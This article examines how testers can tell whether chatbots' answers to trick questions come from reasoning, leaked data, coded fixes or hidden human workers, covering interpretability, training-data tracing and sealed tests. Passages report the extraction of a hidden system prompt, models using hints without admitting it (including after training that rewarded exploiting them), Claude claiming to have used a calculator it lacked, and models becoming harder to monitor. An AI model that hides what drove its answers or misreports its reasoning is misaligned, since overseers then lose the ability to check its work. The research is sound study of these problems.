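The clearest sign of a fix for the word "strawberry" comes from Claude. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out in February 2025, a user known as Pliny the Liberator extracted a system prompt containing an instruction that wasn't in the published version. The instruction, labelled an Easter egg (a hidden joke in software), told Claude what to do if somebody asked about the Rs in "strawberry". Claude was to say "Let me check!" and build a small interactive page whose code counted the three Rs. Another user who asked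 Claude such a question got an interactive page. Because the instruction contained the number three, a correct answer from that page doesn't show whether Claude could count letters.

The evidence about ChatGPT is less direct. Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, had the right answer for "strawberry" but miscounted the letter E in the first sentence of the US Declaration of Independence, getting three of its first ten counts wrong. In a larger test in August 2025, ten models answered the strawberry question 100 times each, and all but Gemini 2.5 Flash were right every time. The models were also asked 274 times how many Bs are in "blueberry". Most still had perfect scores, but GPT-5 Chat, the version of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT, often answered three instead of two.

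If OpenAI had put a set reply into ChatGPT's software, the reply should have survived a change of model. But Gülen (2025) reported in *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* that in December 2025, ChatGPT was giving the old wrong answer again with a newer model. This is evidence against there having been a coded rule before then. It is consistent with OpenAI having trained in a fix that a later version partly lost, and also with nobody having fixed anything.

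On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could now count the Rs in "strawberry" and handle the car wash question. Users immediately asked about "cranberry", and ChatGPT answered one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s…’* (2026) reports getting two for the same word, and infers that the solution might be hard-coded for specific cases. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* mentions the same suspicion. Neither outlet had confirmation from OpenAI.

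9to5Google found that ChatGPT now answered the car wash question correctly, while TechRadar was still told to walk. If every user had been getting a set reply, both reporters would have seen the same answer. OpenAI may have been introducing a change gradually, or the model may have been right only some of the time, but one or two attempts by each reporter aren't enough to tell which.

Answers published online explain the success on "strawberry" at least as well as a patch does. By 2026, many web pages stated that the word has three Rs, and a model could learn this from them without any intervention by OpenAI. TechRadar found similar evidence with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok solved the car wash question and added that the question had become a popular test of whether an AI understands the goal, so the question had evidently appeared in its training data or in a search.

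### How a narrow fix looks in variants

"Cranberry" and "raspberry" also have three Rs, so a chatbot that had learned to answer "three" to any question about Rs in berries would have got them right. The reported answers of one and two therefore suggest that whatever made "strawberry" work was tied to that word. To catch a more general habit of saying "three", a tester needs a variant with a different correct answer, as in the versions of the car wash question where the right answer is to walk.

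The table gives the expected results of two fixes. The first is a set reply of "three" to any question containing the word "strawberry". The second is an instruction to number the letters, like Anthropic's, in a model that follows it correctly.

| Question | Correct | Set reply for "strawberry" | Instruction to number letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rs in "strawberry" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rs in "cranberry" | 3 | Same as before the fix | 3 |
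| Rs in "blueberry" | 2 | Same as before the fix | 2 |
| Rs in "strawberry tart" | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ts in "strawberry" | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The last two rows are the best evidence of a coded rule, because nothing in particular would make a model that merely counts badly answer three to both. A more careful rule that checked the letter and the whole phrase would pass both tests. If someone keeps refining the rule until it counts the letters of any word, they have written a letter-counting program. The system can then count letters, but it does so with that program rather than the model.

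Fine-tuning on a few examples changes parameters that the model also uses for other questions, so the improvement usually extends to close variants, such as a rewording, and fades as the questions become less similar. Memorising a web page has the same effect, so variants alone rarely distinguish a narrow fix by training from a leak. The dates suggest a fix if a fixed snapshot older than the question fails and the next snapshot, released within days of the first complaint, passes, because the question would not have had time to spread widely.

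A tester can also run an experiment. They write 20 new questions of one kind that the chatbot fails and keep them off the web. They ask each question the same number of times, then pick ten at random and use the feedback button to report the answers to those as bad. A month later, they ask all 20 again. Suppose the chatbot now gets nine of the reported questions right and four of the others. If reporting made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in favour of the reported questions would happen about 3% of the time. If the chatbot had simply become more capable, it would improve on both groups about equally, so a large gap would suggest that a person or an automatic process had used the reports.

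If neither group improves, the company may have ignored one user's complaints but might still fix famous failures, which attract more attention. The experiment can therefore show that a company repairs individual answers, but it can't rule that out.

### The chess player with a man inside

The people in these examples finished their work before the user asked anything. Scientific American's *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans* cites a Time magazine investigation that found hundreds of workers in Kenya had been paid no more than $2 an hour to label racist, sexist and violent text so that ChatGPT would learn not to imitate it. The essay describes these workers as hidden behind the screen. Smith's comparison with the Mechanical Turk instead implied a person who is there during the game.

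Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, first showed the Turk at the court of Maria Theresa in Vienna in 1770. It was a life-sized figure in Turkish dress, sitting behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. Before each game, the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors one after another and held up a candle to show the clockwork. Inside, a strong chess player slid back and forth on a movable seat to stay behind whichever doors were closed. Magnets in the pieces moved small metal markers under the board, so he could follow the game. He used levers to guide the figure's arm.

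The Turk beat Napoleon in 1809. Smith wrote that it also beat Houdini, but a fire in Philadelphia destroyed it in 1854, twenty years before Houdini was born.

Johann Maelzel, a showman who had bought the machine after Kempelen's death, took it to the United States in 1826. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, and correctly argued in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836) that a man was inside, though some of his reasons were much better than others.

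1. He held that a machine can calculate because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the last. A machine therefore couldn't play chess by itself. Chess computers have refuted this, most famously when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.
2. He held that a true machine would win every game, and the Turk sometimes lost. But a machine can play chess badly.
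3. He noticed that the Turk didn't move at regular intervals but took its time from its opponent. A person would do that, and so would a computer that searches longer in hard positions.
4. He noticed that Maelzel's assistant, William Schlumberger, was never in sight while the Turk was playing, although he was often around before and after. When Schlumberger fell ill in Richmond, Maelzel put on no games until he had recovered.

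The fourth reason is much stronger than the others, because it would be a strange coincidence if a real machine stopped working whenever one particular man was ill. Poe also got the hiding place wrong. He thought the player climbed up into the figure and watched the board through gauze in its chest.

His first premise is still popular. In 2022, the Mind Matters article "Soylent AI" described GPT-3's replies as so coherent that it was hard to imagine an AI producing them. It proposed a principle of "conservation of understanding", which holds that any system that shows understanding has a person somewhere in it. Anyone who starts from this principle will conclude that a hidden person is behind every good answer, however the machine works. The illness in Richmond suggests that it is better to take the suspected person away and see whether the machine still plays.

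### Three companies that used hidden workers

Several companies have sold services as automated while people did a good part of the work.

| Service | Reported human share | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Google Duplex, which phones restaurants to book tables | In 2019, a person started about 25% of the calls and stepped into about 15% of the rest | Google gave these figures itself and said it was being cautious with businesses |
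| Amazon's Just Walk Out, which charges shoppers without a till | In 2022, people reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales | Amazon disputed the account and said people checked only a small minority of visits |
| nate, an app that promised to fill in online checkouts with AI | According to US prosecutors, effectively 100% | The company had earlier rejected press reports of heavy manual work |

The Duplex figures come from The New York Times, whose reporters also tried the service. People made three of the reporters' four successful bookings. If a person started 25% of the calls and stepped into 15% of the other 75%, people were involved in about 36% of all calls. Google said it used people when, for example, it wasn't sure whether a restaurant took bookings.

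The Information, a technology news site, reported the Just Walk Out figures in 2024, citing a person who had worked on the technology. Amazon's internal target had been 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, and the site reported a team of more than 1,000 people in India. Amazon said these workers mainly labeled video to improve the system. Both accounts could be partly true, because the same review can correct a receipt and serve as a training example.

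In April 2025, prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission sued him. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app completed purchases without people except in rare cases, while hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were typing in the orders. The automation rate of zero was the prosecution's allegation, which no jury had yet examined.

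All three services could hide a delay, because a phone call lasts minutes and a receipt or an order can arrive even later. A chatbot that starts to reply within a second or two leaves a person much less time to step in. Google disclosed its own figures, and the others came from an insider and from prosecutors, who can demand company records. None of the figures came from studying the services' output.

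### Checks for a person answering live

A tester outside the company has to rely on things that people do badly.

A person typing 40 words a minute needs seven and a half minutes to write a 300-word reply, while a chatbot typically produces one in seconds. The tester should record how long each reply takes to start and to finish, and compare these times with its word count. A model's writing time grows fairly steadily with length. The pause before the reply is less informative, because a model that reasons before answering may take a minute on a hard question.

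A person could get round this by pasting in a prepared text. To prevent that, the tester can ask for details nobody could have prepared, such as a 300-word explanation of the car wash answer that mentions a purple umbrella, the number 4,817 and an aunt called Philippa. If the explanation arrives in ten seconds, no person wrote it. Someone could still have chosen between two model drafts in a few seconds, so speed is much better evidence against human writing than against human choosing.

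People also answer one question at a time. Suppose a tester sends 200 different new questions at once through the developer interface and has all the replies 20 seconds later. If each took a person one minute, the company would have needed 600 people (200 × 60/20) ready to answer. The trick question should be in the middle of the batch. Operators limit how many requests a customer can send, so the tester has to stay below that limit or the reply times will include time spent in a queue.

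Testing at odd hours is the weakest of these checks. Staff in one city will be slower at four in the morning on a public holiday, but a company can hire people in several time zones. A slowdown during the day may just mean the computers are busy.

Word probabilities are harder to fake, where the developer interface provides them. If the interface gives the first word of the reply a probability of 80%, that word should come up about 80 times in 100 fresh attempts at a temperature of 1, and between 72 and 88 times in 95% of such tests. A team of people would have to coordinate their replies to match the probabilities they had published. Many services no longer provide these probabilities. Even where they do, a match on one question doesn't rule out a human answer to the next.

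The most conclusive check is to download an open-weight model, disconnect the computer from the internet and ask the model the question. A correct answer then can't come from a live human or a web search. The result applies only to the downloaded copy, because a company that hosts a model with the same name may have added anything around it.

Testing an old copy of a model rules out even more outside help. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, six months before the car wash question appeared, and Li and colleagues ran it themselves. Its preference for driving must therefore have come from earlier training on other material, rather than from a person, a web page about the question or a fix made after the chatbots failed. Although the model was still unreliable, its occasional correct answers were its own.

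### How many people it would take

In July 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. A day has 1,440 minutes, so if a person spent one minute on each prompt, about 1.7 million people would have to be on duty at every moment. With 40-hour weeks, that means a staff of about 7.3 million, before holidays and sick leave. Even at ten seconds per prompt, OpenAI would need about 290,000 people on duty. Use has probably grown since, which would raise these numbers.

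No company could hide a workforce of that size, so people aren't answering every question. Answering only selected questions would take far fewer people.

| Share of prompts that people answer | Prompts a day | People on duty at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 billion | 1.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 million | 1,700 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,500 | 2 |

A chatbot's large number of users doesn't rule out people answering some questions live, because a company could easily afford to keep two people on duty for this. It would need software that recognised a trick question, or a well-known critic's account, before the model replied, and the user would have to wait while somebody typed. There is no evidence that any leading chatbot works this way, and a company has little reason to do it, since fixing the answer through training would be cheaper and would serve every later user too.

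A tester can check whether people are answering only the trick questions by using several new accounts and mixing variants of the trick question with ordinary questions of similar length and difficulty. If people are answering the variants, those replies would take longer. The delay should also grow when the tester sends 50 variants at once, since two people spending a minute on each would need 25 minutes. A longer pause that stays the same regardless of the number of variants is more likely to come from the model's reasoning.

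### A chatbot's admission is no evidence

Eric Holloway, who wrote the 2022 article that accepted GPT-3's claim that humans were answering, published a sequel in January 2023. In *Found! ChatGPT’s Humans in the Loop!*, he announced that ChatGPT had explicitly admitted it too, and printed parts of the conversation. He opens by telling ChatGPT that it has just said humans were writing the responses. ChatGPT replies that GPT-3 "generates text on its own", and in the next sentence that the OpenAI team is filtering and editing this very response. Later he tells it that all its answers in that part of the conversation are human-driven, and it accepts that too.

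Holloway could easily check ChatGPT's claim that OpenAI acknowledged the editing on its website and in its documentation. He searched and found only advice that customers should have a person review the model's output before using it. When he showed ChatGPT this passage, it replied that this was what it had meant. Holloway accepted the reinterpretation, although ChatGPT had originally presented this advice for customers as a description of what OpenAI's own staff did.

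In the transcript that Mind Matters published, Holloway asked the chatbot in 2022 how humans could answer so quickly, and mentioned that some replies took longer than others. He asked it to explain the difference, but timing the replies and comparing those times with their lengths would have given him real evidence.

By Bayes' rule, such an admission is weak evidence of hidden staff. Suppose that a model with nobody behind it agrees with leading questions of this kind half the time. A company that secretly employed people would tell them to deny it, so suppose that they would admit it 5% of the time. The admission is then ten times as likely to come from a model alone, and should make the tester less inclined to believe in hidden staff. These rates are guesses, but the admission supports Holloway only if hidden staff would confess more often than a model would agree with its user.

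A denial from the chatbot is equally weak evidence. The tester can check this by starting one new chat with "Since people edit your replies, how many work each shift?" and another with "Since nobody edits your replies, how do you avoid mistakes?" If the chatbot accepts both assumptions, its replies depend on the question and not on how the company works. A statement by a company spokesperson is better evidence, because the spokesperson can find out the facts and the company may face legal consequences for lying.

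## Read the model's reasoning and internal workings

A chatbot's account of how it reached an answer may be more useful than its account of who works for its developer, which has little value. Many current models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they reply. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also examine its internal calculations, and those who have its training data can look for documents that contributed to an answer.

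### What written reasoning can reveal

If search is off and a model's reasoning names the riddle it was given, the riddle was almost certainly in the training data. This is most useful for riddles less famous than the one about the surgeon, because it is harder to assume that they were in the data. The model may still have worked out the answer, since it can recognise a riddle and still check the wording.

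If the model's reasoning on the car wash question includes the fact that the car has to be there, the model may have recommended driving for that reason. On the original question, this is weak evidence that the model worked out the answer itself, because it could have learned the explanation along with the answer. Similar reasoning on a new variant of the question is better evidence.

The order of the steps matters too, because a model writes its words in sequence and a reason written after the answer can't have produced it. One of the replies Jo collected recommended walking and only then concluded that the car had to be at the car wash. Even a reason written first may not have produced the answer, because the model's internal calculations may already have favoured it.

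Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They can't easily observe that process, so they usually look for inconsistencies, such as a model changing its answer because of a hint but giving another reason. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints.

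### How often models admit to using a hint

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the science benchmark GPQA. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the experiment and repeats it on other models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option.
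3. If the answer changes to that option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer. When the researchers trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting hints, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

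Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
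| The question's hidden data lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's experiment. Young suggests that this is partly because the new hints were more explicit and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. Scoring methods also gave very different results within Young's study. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% when Claude was the judge and 97.3% under a second method. The second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the scoring rule.

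Wrong hints may also be easier to catch. According to Young, another study gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, and the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A tester tracing the source of a correct answer is looking for the helpful kind, because a leaked answer is usually right.

A tester can conclude little from reasoning that doesn't mention a leaked copy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model got its answer from a leaked copy, that such a model would mention the copy 25% of the time, and that a model with no copy would never mention one. By Bayes' rule, if the reasoning doesn't mention a copy, the chance of a leak falls only from 50% to 43%. If a model with a copy would mention it just 2% of the time, the chance stays above 49%. The true rate for leaks may be even lower, because a hint is in the prompt, while a memorised answer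 comes with no record of where the model learned it.

The tester also needs to see the model's reasoning, not just its reply. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its final replies. The tester can read the full reasoning of open-weight models, but some commercial services show only a summary.

A more demanding check is to edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there. Young describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them. How much the answers changed depended heavily on the task. With the car wash question, a tester could replace "the car has to get there" with "the person has to get there". If the model still recommends driving, its answer didn't depend on that sentence. Anyone with an open-weight model can do this for little more than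 the cost of running it, but many commercial services don't let users edit the reasoning.

Reading the reasoning takes little effort and works on current models, provided the model writes its reasoning out. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the problems earlier models could solve.

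### How researchers trace the steps inside a model

A model uses its parameters to turn each word of a text into long lists of numbers, which determine the next word. Most of these numbers respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe a way round this in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a more readable "replacement model" to imitate part of the original. Most of its units, called features, are inactive at any given time, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas.

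In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. Their replacement model had 30 million features. To trace an answer, they did the following:

1. They ran a prompt and recorded which features became active.
2. They calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final word.
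3. They removed the features that made little difference, then labelled and grouped the rest by hand.
4. They changed some of these features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as the trace predicted.

Given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or combined the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut operating alongside these steps, so a single answer can come partly from a remembered association and partly from working something out.

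### What changing a step adds

Finding active Texas features doesn't prove that Claude used them to reach its answer. The word "Dallas" might activate them even in a model that had memorised the whole sentence, just as it might remind a person of cowboys without affecting their answer. To find out whether the answer depended on Texas, Lindsey and colleagues had to change those features.

When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. Then they left the question about Dallas unchanged but replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar question about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

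Memorisation is a less likely explanation for this result than for a correct answer to a variant. If a tester had simply asked about Oakland, a model that had memorised both sentences would have passed. But Claude can have seen hardly any text saying that Sacramento is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its answer changed to match the swapped step, so it must have been using that step.

Some of these experiments test less than they seem to, because the technique holds certain early calculations fixed, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in Claude's answers, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

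A researcher could trace the car wash question in an open-weight model in the same way. The distance sweeps by Li and colleagues measured only the final preference for walking or driving. The researcher might find features that represent where the car has to be, and could then suppress them. If the model then switched from "drive" to "walk", its answer had depended on the hidden condition.

### When the explanation doesn't match the calculation

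Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it said it had used the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the trace showed that one set of features estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

Claude described a correct way to add the numbers, but it had added them a different way. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic as training adjusts its parameters. A tester who asks a chatbot how it solved a trick question may likewise get a good explanation of a method the chatbot didn't use.

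The addition example also complicates the distinction between memory and ability. Claude had memorised that adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, but it could use this fact almost anywhere. The same feature was active in a list of citations, where Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Almost any ability probably includes remembered pieces, so the source of an answer depends on whether the model remembered the whole answer or put it together.

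Tracing can also show whether a chain of thought is faithful. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases:

- Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem. The trace showed it using the square root of 64, as its written reasoning stated.
- It had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation.
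- It had the cosine problem again, but this time the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply by 5, so Claude worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8.

In the third case, the reasoning changed to fit each suggested answer. In the square-root problem, Claude kept getting the right answer whatever the user suggested. Someone who can't see the model's internal workings can repeat this part of the experiment by suggesting different wrong answers to a trick question. If the reasoning always arrives at the suggested answer, it is not how the model finds its answer.

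### Why few testers can trace a model

Tracing requires the model's parameters, so outsiders can trace open-weight models, but only Anthropic can trace Claude. It also takes skill. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. That doesn't include training a replacement model with millions of features. The original car wash question is short enough to trace, but a long chain of thought would take far more work.

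Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from this method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even a successful trace captures only a fraction of the calculation. It leaves out how the model decides which earlier words to draw on, so it couldn't show why Claude used the suggested answer of 4. If a trace shows no sign of a memorised riddle, the memory may be in a part the method doesn't cover.

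These results also come from one small model that is two years old. They prove that a language model can combine facts internally, but they can't show how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra answers a particular trick question.

### OLMoTrace searches for the words of a reply

Tests for leaked datasets start from the questions, but OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from a model's reply and looks for passages that also appear word for word in the model's training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025, *OLMoTrace*) built it for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of the three models covered, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

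Reading all of that for every reply would take far too long. The tool therefore uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, much like a dictionary. Each comparison halves the part of the list that is left to search, so about 43 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. The tool processes a reply as follows:

1. Starting from each word in the reply, it finds the longest run of text that also appears in the training data.
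2. It drops runs that are part of a longer match.
3. It keeps the most distinctive ones, up to a limit of about one run for every 20 tokens in the reply.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how relevant they are to the conversation.

The tool finds distinctive runs by multiplying together the frequencies of each run's tokens in the training data. If two tokens each make up 1% of the text, their product is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If each makes up 0.001%, it is 1 in 10 billion. The tool selects runs with lower products, which tend to be long or contain rare words, over phrases like "one of the".

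The search took about 4.5 seconds for replies averaging 458 tokens, on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. The institute put the tool on its public website, so users could trace a reply from an OLMo model without owning such a machine. The tool works with any model whose full training data is available, so a developer of a closed model could build the same thing, but outsiders can't use it on Claude, GPT or Gemini.

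A match can be revealing, but it doesn't prove that the training data caused the reply. OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tool found one of its calculation steps, that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the fine-tuning data. This calculation appears in many textbooks, so finding it doesn't mean that the problem's solution had leaked. Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the documents as causes of a reply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, is less careful when it traces pieces of a short biography of Celine Dion to the training data and describes this as attributing memorised content. Biographies of her are likely to share phrases even if their authors didn't copy them.

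Like other searches for shared runs of words, the tool misses rewordings. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match in two, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens but was ineffective at tracing passages longer than 15 tokens to their source.

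With a trick question, the tester should trace a long explanation rather than a one-word answer, then read the matching documents. A page that contains the riddle and its solution is good evidence of a leak. If the only matches are phrases such as "you need to drive", the tester learns nothing about where the answer came from.

### Influence functions estimate which documents mattered

To find out whether a document affected an answer, a developer could remove it from the training data, train the model again, and compare the answers. Doing this for millions of documents is impossible in practice. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They calculate how the parameters would change if one document counted slightly more in training, and how that would change the probability of the reply:

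I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here x is the document, θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the reply, and L is the model's error in predicting the document. ∇ means the rate of change as each parameter increases. H describes how sharply the total training error curves, which determines how far one document can move the parameters.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and increasing it raises the reply's log-probability at a rate of 2 and lowers the error on the document at a rate of 0.5. If H is 4, the influence is −2 × (1/4) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The document therefore raised the reply's log-probability by an estimated 0.25, which makes the reply about 1.28 times as probable. A negative influence would mean that the document made the reply less probable.

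*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare how models recall facts with how they solve problems. Two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. The researchers then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

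| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer there | Two questions | None |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the fact. For mathematical questions, they tended to show a procedure, such as a formula or a short program for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Each document also tended to have less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. This pattern would be expected if the models had learned a method from many examples instead of looking up a stored answer.

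Ruis and colleagues checked whether the 5 million documents contained answers to the mathematical questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500. The models had seen those answers but apparently did not rely on them much. The researchers also tested the method by removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

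The finding is good evidence that language models can solve simple problems by a general method, even when some of the answers are in their training data. But it covers only easy mathematics that the models could already do reliably, and trick questions may be different. Ruis and colleagues accept that models can instead retrieve an answer that occurs often enough in the training data, as the answers to famous riddles may.

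Influence functions require the parameters, the training data and a lot of computing power. Ranking all the training documents for one question would take about as much computation as the original training, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. A sample that size would be about 1 in 1,800 of OLMo's training data. If a riddle appeared in 100 of OLMo's documents, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including one. The study also left out the fine-tuning data, where a targeted fix would appear. Both models it studied were much smaller than today's leading models, and only the developers of those leading models have the parameters and data needed to repeat the study on them.

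For an open model such as OLMo, a researcher could avoid most of the computation by first searching the training data, including the fine-tuning data, for the riddle, and then estimating the influence of the documents that contain it instead of every document. If those documents influence the answer much more than ordinary pages about surgeons and families do, the model is probably relying on a remembered riddle.

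## Run a test others can trust and report what help the system had

For most well-known chatbots, only the developer can trace the documents and internal steps behind an answer. But any tester can rule out some sources by using questions that nobody outside the test has seen. A correct answer to such a question can't come from a leaked copy of it, a web page about it or a fix made for it.

A tester can prepare as follows:

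1. Write new questions without a chatbot's help.
2. Have a few people answer them in person or on paper.
3. Put the questions, correct answers, scoring rule, number of attempts and name of the snapshot in one file.
4. Publish a hash of the file, which fixes its contents without revealing them.
5. Ask all the questions in one session, then treat them as used.
6. Publish the file and every reply.

A tester can easily leak a question while writing it. Asking a chatbot to polish the wording shows the question to that chatbot's developer. Pasting the full text into a search engine to check that it is new shows it to the search company, which is a problem if that company, such as Google, also makes the chatbot being tested. Searching for a few keywords is safer.

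First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published, takes stricter precautions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless the service kept no data. Contributors also agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. The organisers then tried the candidate problems on several models and dropped two that, although newly written, could be answered from published work. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and a search by a model found a paper from which the answer to the other followed quickly.

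### What a published hash proves

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. The tester posts the hash on a public site that shows the date. After the test they post the file, and anyone can recalculate its hash and compare it with the one posted earlier.

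Smith could have used a hash in 2022, when he predicted that the labelers would soon fix the failures. He told one of his sons, so readers had only his word for it. A hash would have proved when he made the prediction. If the file had also listed every question he meant to ask, readers would have had a better idea of whether he tried seven questions or seventy.

If a question is short, someone who suspects its wording can calculate the hashes of likely versions until one matches. An ordinary computer can try a million in about a second. Adding a line of random characters to the file prevents such guessing.

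The hash proves that the file existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the questions were secret. A tester could also post the hashes of ten files and later release only the file with the most striking result, so readers should ask about any hashes whose files the tester never released.

### Why sending a secret question discloses it

When a tester sends a question to a chatbot, encryption protects the question on the way, but the company's server has to decrypt it before the model can answer. The company then has the question, and whether it ends up in training data depends on how the company handles its records.

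Some companies promise zero data retention, meaning they don't store the questions they receive. A tester can't verify this from outside, and even an honest company can make a mistake. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that discussions of outside testing have focused on protecting developers' secrets and neglected those of testers. One of their examples is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" puzzles, because running the fully held-out ones on OpenAI's servers would have exposed them.

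A question therefore stays secret for only one session with a company's chatbot. The tester can ask the question 20 times within an hour, before anyone is likely to have acted on it. But testing next year's model requires new questions. The tester could write 100 at the start, divide them randomly into five sets of 20, and use one set a year.

But small question sets make comparisons uncertain. If two models score around 50% on different sets of 20 questions, their scores have to differ by about 31 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 100 questions each, a difference of 14 points is enough.

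### The sealed test of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which Google couldn't read the questions and the testers couldn't see the model's parameters. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a leading company's private model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model Google released in 2025.

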